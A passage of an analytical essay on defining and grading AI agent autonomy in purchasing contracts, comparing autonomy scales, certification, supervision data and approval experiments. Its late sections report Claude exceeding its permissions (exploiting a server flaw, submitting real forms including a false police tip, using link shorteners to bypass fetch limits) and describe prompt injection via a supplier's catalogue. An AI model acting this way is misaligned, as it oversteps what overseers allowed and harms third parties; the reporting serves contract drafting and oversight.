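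- **L1, operator:** The user plans the work, and the agent helps when asked.
- **L2, collaborator:** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any point.
- **L3, consultant:** The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
- **L4, approver:** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs something such as a password or consent to a consequential action.
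- **L5, observer:** The user can read a log and press an emergency off switch, but has no other way to intervene.

In this scheme autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has the same model and tools at all five levels and gets the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At L2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis themselves. At L4, the agent displays its plan without asking for comments, and stops only for things like a login or confirming the report's format. At L5, it delivers a finished report.

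All five versions produce a report, and none of them buys anything. The level therefore measures how much the user takes part in the work, not what the agent can change in the outside world. The drafting aid in configuration 1 is at L1 if a clerk tells it which suppliers to look up. The same aid can't spend money, but it could be at L4 or even L5 if it researches suppliers all night and presents a finished draft order in the morning.

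Configuration 2 is at L4 if the clerk sees nothing until the request for approval arrives. Configuration 3 is harder to place because the manager who discusses the restocking plan is a consultant, which suggests L3, but the assistant then places 26 orders without asking anyone. Feng and colleagues expect agents at the lower levels to also seek consent for consequential actions, so configuration 3 doesn't really qualify for L3. A supplier could still claim L3 because of the planning conversation, and its product would then have a lower autonomy grade than a competing product whose orders are all checked by a clerk.

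The definition of a "user" creates another loophole. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or an AI. In configuration 4, the second model didn't issue the request, so its approvals don't count as the user's involvement and the assistant is at L5, unless difficult cases go to a person. But if the supplier adds a "purchasing manager" agent that asks the assistant to restock the offices and then approves each order, that agent is the user and the assistant is at L4, even though no person oversees it. A contract that adopts these levels should say that the user is a natural person.

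### Scoring the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose assessing an agent's autonomy by reading its code instead of running it, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of damage during the test. They inspect the scaffold rather than the model, and grade each of five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Two attributes concern the agent's impact: the actions it can take and the environment it works in. The other three concern oversight: how freely the agents in a system interact, whether they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

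Many of the grades depend on settings in AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. One setting determines when an agent asks for human input, and its values are "always", "terminate" and "never". An agent set to "always" gets the lower autonomy grade for that attribute, and one set to "never" gets the higher grade.

In a trial, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight got the higher grade for actions, mostly because they could run their own code, and seven got it for working without consulting a person. Developers usually kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, which suggests that whoever chooses the defaults has a lot of influence. Composio was an exception, consistently overriding the default that keeps an agent's code in a protected environment.

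The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but they scored only 0.30 for actions. The code doesn't always show what an agent can do, because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. This is a serious weakness for a contract, because a buyer most needs to know what the agent can do.

The grades for actions are also too coarse for purchasing. A tool that searches a catalogue and a tool that submits orders are both "pre-configured tools for specific actions", so the drafting aid and the overnight buyer could get the same middle grade.

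A careless reading of the code could also miss a lot. Under the "always" setting, an AutoGen agent may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply, so the setting alone doesn't prove that a person answered. Two of the ten applications each had one sub-agent that dealt with a person, while the sub-agents that did the work ran without human involvement. If the purchasing assistant's approval setting is stored in a customer's account rather than in the code, an inspector would see only the default. To get a good grade, a supplier could also submit one version for inspection and run another on its servers.

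### Four scales in place of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that autonomy is only one of the properties that matter. They give each agent a profile with four grades, each from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy:** how far the agent can act without outside direction.
- **Efficacy:** how much it can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is.
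- **Goal complexity:** whether it can break a goal into parts and balance them.
- **Generality:** how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that could operate a computer, both score 3 for autonomy, so a rule based on autonomy alone would treat them alike. However, AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can't affect anything beyond the board, while Claude scores 3. A Waymo driverless car scores 4 on both measures.

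The purchasing assistant might get 3 or 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. These grades hardly change between configurations, because the assistant does the same set of closely related tasks no matter how much a clerk supervises it. They may help a regulator think about AI in general, but they give the parties to a purchasing contract little to negotiate.

Efficacy should be the useful measure for a purchasing assistant, because it would distinguish drafting an order from sending it. However, the scale's environments don't suit online purchases well. An environment can be simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical (the agent handles objects without human help). An assistant that orders paper through an API doesn't clearly fit either of the last two. No clerk relays the order, but the assistant doesn't handle the paper, and warehouse staff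 may pick and pack it. An assistant with a limited range of actions therefore scores 2 or 3 for efficacy, depending on which category applies.

### Where the scales disagree

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a more recent scheme, which is closer to how contracts work because its five levels depend on what the agent is authorized to do. An agent at A0 only observes, and at A1 it recommends or proposes actions. At A2 it acts after "required human approval or equivalent external confirmation", at A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents. The paper does not present these levels as universal.

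The table places the five configurations on each scale. For Cihon and colleagues' method, it shows only the grade for consulting a person.

| Scale | 1: drafts only | 2: person approves each order | 3: person approves plan | 4: second model approves | 5: scheduled, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, user's role | L1 to L5, depending on the research | L4 if the clerk only approves | L3 while planning, then L4 or L5 | L5, or L4 if hard cases go to a person | L5, or L4 if orders over the limit go to a person |
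| Cihon and colleagues, human input | Depends on what it asks while drafting | Probably middle | Middle or higher | Higher | Higher |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.1 or A.2 | A.3 | A.3 | A.3 or A.4 | A.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.2 | E.2 | E.2 or E.3 | E.2 or E.3 | E.2 or E.3 |
| *Continuous Authorization*, authority | A1 | A2 | A2 or A3 | A2 or A3 | A3, or A4 if it delegates |

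The scales' grades are closest for scheduled buying, which a simple review test already identifies. They differ most for the drafting aid, which has the lowest level of authority but can fall at nearly any level on the scale of user roles.

Configuration 4's level is uncertain on most of the scales, for much the same reason. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that outside control could sometimes come from another AI system, and the authority scale accepts confirmation "equivalent" to a person's. A supplier could argue that a second model provides either the control or the confirmation. Here too, specifying a "natural person" would remove the uncertainty.

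Labels from different scales are easy to confuse. Configuration 2 is A.3 on one scale and A2 on another, and on the second scale A3 means that the agent buys alone within its limits. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium that compares definitions and scales, includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues use the same two words for the user, in the opposite order. A contract that limits an agent to "Level 3" therefore has to name the scale, its authors and its date.

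### Who assigns the grade

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate for that maximum level. This is a clear improvement on the driving levels, because the maker's stated intention would no longer be enough to set the level.

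If the certificate states a maximum level, a purchasing assistant whose approval setting lets any customer switch from configuration 2 to configuration 5 would need an L5 certificate, and a cautious buyer would learn little from it. The supplier could get a lower grade only by selling a version in which the customer can't turn approvals off.

A less obvious flaw in the proposed test is that it can give an agent a lower autonomy grade for making more mistakes, even if nobody catches those mistakes in practice. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is graded L5. If it fails, testers give it progressively more help until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. Suppose the required rate is 95% of 200 test orders. The assistant gets 178 right alone, and 192 right when a person can reject bad orders,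 so its grade is L4. The supplier then installs a better model that gets 191 right alone, and the grade rises to L5. Yet the owner might have been running both versions overnight without supervision.

The test measures how much help an agent needs, whereas a buyer wants to know how much supervision it gets. An evaluator could fix this by testing the agent with the approval settings the buyer will use and recording which actions it takes without a person's approval.

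No public standards body seems ready to assign grades. NIST, the US standards institute, does not appear to have published a scale of autonomy. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to support industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents can work securely and with one another. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists the initiative's early projects as a request for information on securing agents, listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, and a concept paper on agents' identity.

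Buyers can already ask for a commercial certificate called AIUC-1. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, it suits companies whose customers or procurement teams are pressing them to show how they govern AI. An auditor independently evaluates whether the evidence conforms to the standard. AIUC, the company behind the standard, accredits the auditors. Such a certificate may be good evidence of security practices, but a buyer can't tell from it whether the assistant is in configuration 2 or 5.

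Companies can also grade the agents they build for their own use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels for this purpose and applies stricter controls at higher levels. Self-assessment makes sense inside a company because the company bears any loss from a wrong grade. In a sales contract, the supplier may save money by choosing a low grade while the customer bears the loss.

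### One product with several grades

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five user roles to 30 products and found that most operate across a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which the Ninth Circuit classed as a tool, ranged from L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, operated at L1 to L3 while a customer designed an agent and at L5 once the agent ran on automatic triggers.

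A single grade for Breeze would therefore mislead either the person designing an agent or the person affected by it. SAE avoids this problem for cars by grading each feature separately, so one car can have a Level 2 highway assistant and a Level 4 parking system. The parties to a purchasing contract could likewise grade each kind of action, as an authority table does.

The index also shows that a grade does not guarantee particular controls. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off switch at L5, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, including Breeze, despite their autonomous execution. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour, so the agents may have undocumented stop buttons. Still, a buyer who writes "L5" into a contract and assumes that it includes an off switch could be disappointed, so the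 contract should list the required controls as well as the level.

### When a grade expires

Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a certificate covers an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then reapply. The certifying body could review minor updates faster. If a vendor gave the drafting aid a tool for submitting orders, the certificate would need renewal even if the user's role stayed the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise expect an agent's profile to change with its tools and deployment.

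Renewal depends on someone reporting the change. A supplier might update a prompt without thinking of it as a technical specification, or deliberately split a large change into small ones and describe each as minor. To prevent this, the contract could list the changes that require a new assessment, as a good change-control clause does, and require both the supplier and the customer to report the changes they make.

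### Levels in contracts and tenders

At least one supplier already uses autonomy levels in its contract. Autonoma sells AI agents that write source code, configurations and security reports, and its customer licence defines a "proprietary 4-level autonomy progression system". At Level 1, "Learning", agents observe the customer's work without taking action. At Level 2, "Recommendation", they suggest actions but need the customer's explicit approval before carrying them out. Level 3 is called "Assisted".

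Configuration 2 would be Level 2 on Autonoma's scale but L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The word "explicit" makes it harder to treat a customer's silence as consent. Because the scale belongs to the supplier, a customer should check who can move an agent up a level and whether the supplier can redefine the levels during the contract.

Public tenders don't appear to use numbered levels yet. *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), a tender notice from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes its product as an "agentic-AI-powered virtual companion". A 2026 US Air Force notice, republished by the procurement site Cleat, refers to a platform for "autonomous and semi-autonomous AI agents". A bidder can't tell from either phrase which actions would need a person's approval.

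A public buyer could put autonomy levels in an authority table, for example by allowing orders above $500 only at A2. If the table also defined approval as precisely as the private buyer's table did, the level would be mainly a convenient label, and the supplier would gain nothing by arguing for a lower one.

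## What changes in agent software do to these definitions

A contract classifies an AI agent as it was when the parties signed, but the software and the way people supervise it keep changing. Data from 2026 show how much supervision varies in practice and help show which of the five tests for an agent (capability, review, reliance, access and product) would give the same answer a year later.

### How people supervise agents in practice

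Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers who reach Claude through its API, along with data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow tasks from start to finish. The study defines agents by capability, counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Under a review test, the same product would therefore count as an agent in at least a fifth of a new user's sessions and two-fifths of an experienced user's, even if the contract and the model stayed the same.

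Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That kind of supervision doesn't count under a review test, because some actions have already taken effect by the time the user steps in. Late intervention matters less in programming, where people can test code before releasing it, than in purchasing, where a supplier may refuse to cancel an order.

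The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it. Running time would be a poor legal threshold in any case, because the purchasing assistant could place 40 bad orders in 45 seconds or compare chairs for an hour without buying any.

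The study covers one company's models, and many of its strongest findings come from a single product used mainly for programming. Claude, which did much of the classifying, classified 73% of the API tool calls as having some human involvement. Anthropic's checks showed that Claude sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. But a customer may also have someone review the results later in its own systems, where Anthropic can't see it.

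Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company earns more when agents do more work, so buyers have reason to treat this advice with some caution. More usefully for drafters, Anthropic also argues that autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together.

### What suppliers disclose

A buyer needs facts about a product to apply a definition to it, and suppliers publish few of them. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. They asked the companies for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments.

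To apply a review test, the buyer needs to know which actions wait for a person's approval. Three of the developer tools asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. A purchasing assistant built like those browser agents would stop at the checkout, as in configuration 2, but do everything before that unsupervised. For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

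An access test doesn't depend on approvals, but website owners often can't tell that a visitor is software. Of the 30 products, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable identifying text and network addresses that a website could check. Six used identifying text like Chrome's and home or local network addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

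### Five changes to the purchasing assistant

The table shows how five common changes affect the purchasing assistant under the sample definitions for the five tests. The first four rows start from configuration 2, in which a clerk approves each order. The last row starts from configuration 1, the drafting aid.

| Change | Capability | Review | Reliance | Access | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
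| Clerk turns on automatic approval | Same | Becomes an agent | Becomes an agent | Same | Same |
| Second model approves orders | Same | Becomes an agent | Becomes an agent | Same | Same |
| Assistant starts other agents | Same | Depends on whether they need approval too | Same | Same | May change if another product does the work |
| Assistant runs on a schedule, and clerk still approves | Same | Same | May change if approval becomes careless | Same | Same |
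| Update adds an ordering tool, and clerk approves orders | Same, unless the wording is narrow | Same | Same | Becomes an agent | Same, unless the vendor relabels it |

Users rarely switch to automatic approval all at once. A clerk might tick "don't ask again" for toner but keep approving other orders, such as chairs. The review test would then cover the toner orders but not the chair orders. Such rules are common in coding. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule letting commands run without a prompt by June 2026, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A purchasing clerk could make the same mistake by pre-approving orders from a supplier that turns out to be a marketplace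 selling all kinds of goods.

Approval by a second model is spreading beyond programmers. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, its version of this setting, the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The setting can also change during a job, because Claude Code goes back to asking a person if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A purchasing assistant with the same design could start the night in configuration 4 and be waiting for a clerk's approval by morning, so a contract needs to classify each order rather than the session.

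When the assistant starts other agents, the result depends on whether they inherit its approval setting. Suppose it starts six copies to negotiate with six suppliers, and the clerk sees only the final order. If a copy can accept a minimum purchase without asking, it can make a commitment that nobody has reviewed. The assistant might also pass the job to another company's agent, which has its own settings. Six of the 30 products in the index supported A2A, a protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another, and all six were business platforms. The capability test works well if the contract treats all the agents together as one system. If the test is applied to each agent separately, it might miss a copy that only fetches one price.

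Running on a schedule doesn't change any of the five answers by itself. The assistant could draft 60 orders overnight and leave them for a clerk to approve in the morning. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses coding agents in roughly this way, with staff reviewing the overnight work the next day. But products often drop approval when they add a schedule or trigger. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, yet agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues found six other products whose agents could start when an email arrived or a database changed, then work with nobody involved. A contract should therefore cover separately how a run starts and who approves its actions.

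Adding an ordering tool changes whether software meets a narrow capability test, such as "can place orders", but not whether it meets a broad one. Such updates are routine. Of the 30 products, 24 were new or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT began as a chatbot in 2022, so a product list limited to "agentic systems" would have excluded it then but included later versions under the same name.

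The customer can also add tools without any update from the vendor. Twenty of the products supported MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to outside tools. If an employee uses MCP to connect the drafting aid to a supplier's ordering service, a clause requiring the vendor to announce changes won't apply, because the vendor hasn't changed anything.

### How much a person's approval is worth

Review tests depend on a person usually stopping a bad action when they see it. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the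 clerk with 60 orders waiting should probably not approve them all in one sitting.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode stopped alone. A customer that requires approval from a person as well as a second model may therefore gain very little safety if the person approves prompts without checking them carefully, though it would still have a person to hold responsible.

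The experiment has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they had less reason to look closely than a clerk who will have to explain a mistaken order. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. It separately examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

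The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts wear people down and that auto mode is the better solution, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a supplier could add a line to its catalogue instructing the purchasing assistant to ignore cheaper offers.

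Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and the firm tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review. Much of the difference came from the main models. Without any reviewer, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on average against the latest Claude models. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which may do better. Even so, a contract that merely allows "approval by a second model" can cover products that differ widely in what they catch.

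Expert reviewers defer to software too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A rule that requires a qualified reviewer, like the one in Anthropic's usage policy, should therefore help, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

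What reviewers are asked to approve may matter as much as who they are. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect a preference for another approach rather than concern about risk. Still, the figures suggest that a manager who approves one restocking plan (configuration 3) could give it more thought than a clerk gives to any of 26 separate orders (configuration 2). Only configuration 2 would count as supervised under a review test that requires approval of each action.

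### New York City's hiring law

A reliance test might avoid this problem, because it measures how much the decision depends on the software rather than whether someone clicked. New York City has tried one in Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. Since 5 July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit for any such tool (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

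The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies only on its score or other simple output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose a company uses the purchasing assistant to score applicants for a warehouse job. If the score counts for 30% of the decision, the interview for 25%, and each other criterion for less, the law applies. If the company swaps the first two weights, the law no longer applies, even if the hiring manager sees the score before the interview and is influenced by it.

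Employers make this judgement themselves. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says employers have "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them, and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

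Those figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring algorithm, and others may have decided that theirs didn't influence decisions enough to count. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, which is why Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares how often a tool selects one group with how often it selects the most favoured group, and a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The high ratios could mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results concluded that they didn't have to publish.

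Official checks have not removed the doubt. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. An employer could still argue that its tool falls outside the definition.

Even an employer that commissions an audit has a lot of discretion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. I don't expect a private contract with a reliance test to work better if it copies this design. It could instead require the party claiming an exemption to write down how much weight the software's output gets, and let the other party compare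 that with actual decisions.

### Agents that work around their limits

Singapore's framework and the authority table for the purchasing assistant describe an agent by its permissions rather than by people's behaviour, so their descriptions are correct only while the agent stays within those permissions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups unintended actions by Claude into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

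The forms are the closest parallel to the purchasing assistant. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports a case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". A drafting aid that fills in a supplier's order form and is supposed to leave submission to a clerk could fail in the same way. Its owner would describe it as configuration 1, but it would have acted like configuration 5 for that order.

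In the Philadelphia case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the site's form to say it might have information about a case. Filling in forms was arguably within the task, so a list of permitted actions might not have prevented this unless it distinguished a police tip from something like a newsletter sign-up.

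Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so readers can't tell how often any of this happens. The cases also came from Anthropic's own tests and internal use, where conditions may differ from those in a customer's purchasing department. Anthropic was still reviewing more transcripts at the time. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour, although that software blocked every case in the report.

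A single workaround can undermine a definition based on permissions. Suppose a contract defines an "AI Agent" as software "authorised to place orders", and the vendor indemnifies the customer for an agent's unauthorised actions. The vendor's drafting assistant can read web pages but has no ordering tool. However, one supplier's site lets regular customers reorder by opening a link, and the assistant opens it. The order was unauthorised, but the vendor could refuse to pay for the kind of accident the indemnity was meant to cover, because the software was never authorised to place orders and so wasn't an "AI Agent".

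A capability test does better here, but only if "can place orders" refers to what the software can do rather than to its listed tools. The customer would argue that the order itself proves the ability. The vendor would reply that the supplier's carelessly built website made the order possible. A review test gives the customer a simpler argument, because the order took effect before anyone had reviewed it, whatever the settings were.

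Usage data, experiments and incident reports can't show which of these arguments a court would accept, or whether a two-second click is a "review". A court would interpret the words the parties chose and might care little that most people click without looking. These sources also don't measure how purchasing departments supervise their agents, since the detailed figures come mostly from programmers. The parties can settle the reordering dispute in advance by defining an agent as software that places an order or is able to, "whether or not it has permission". They should also test the drafting aid on a copy of a supplier's website before describing it in the contract as unable to buy.
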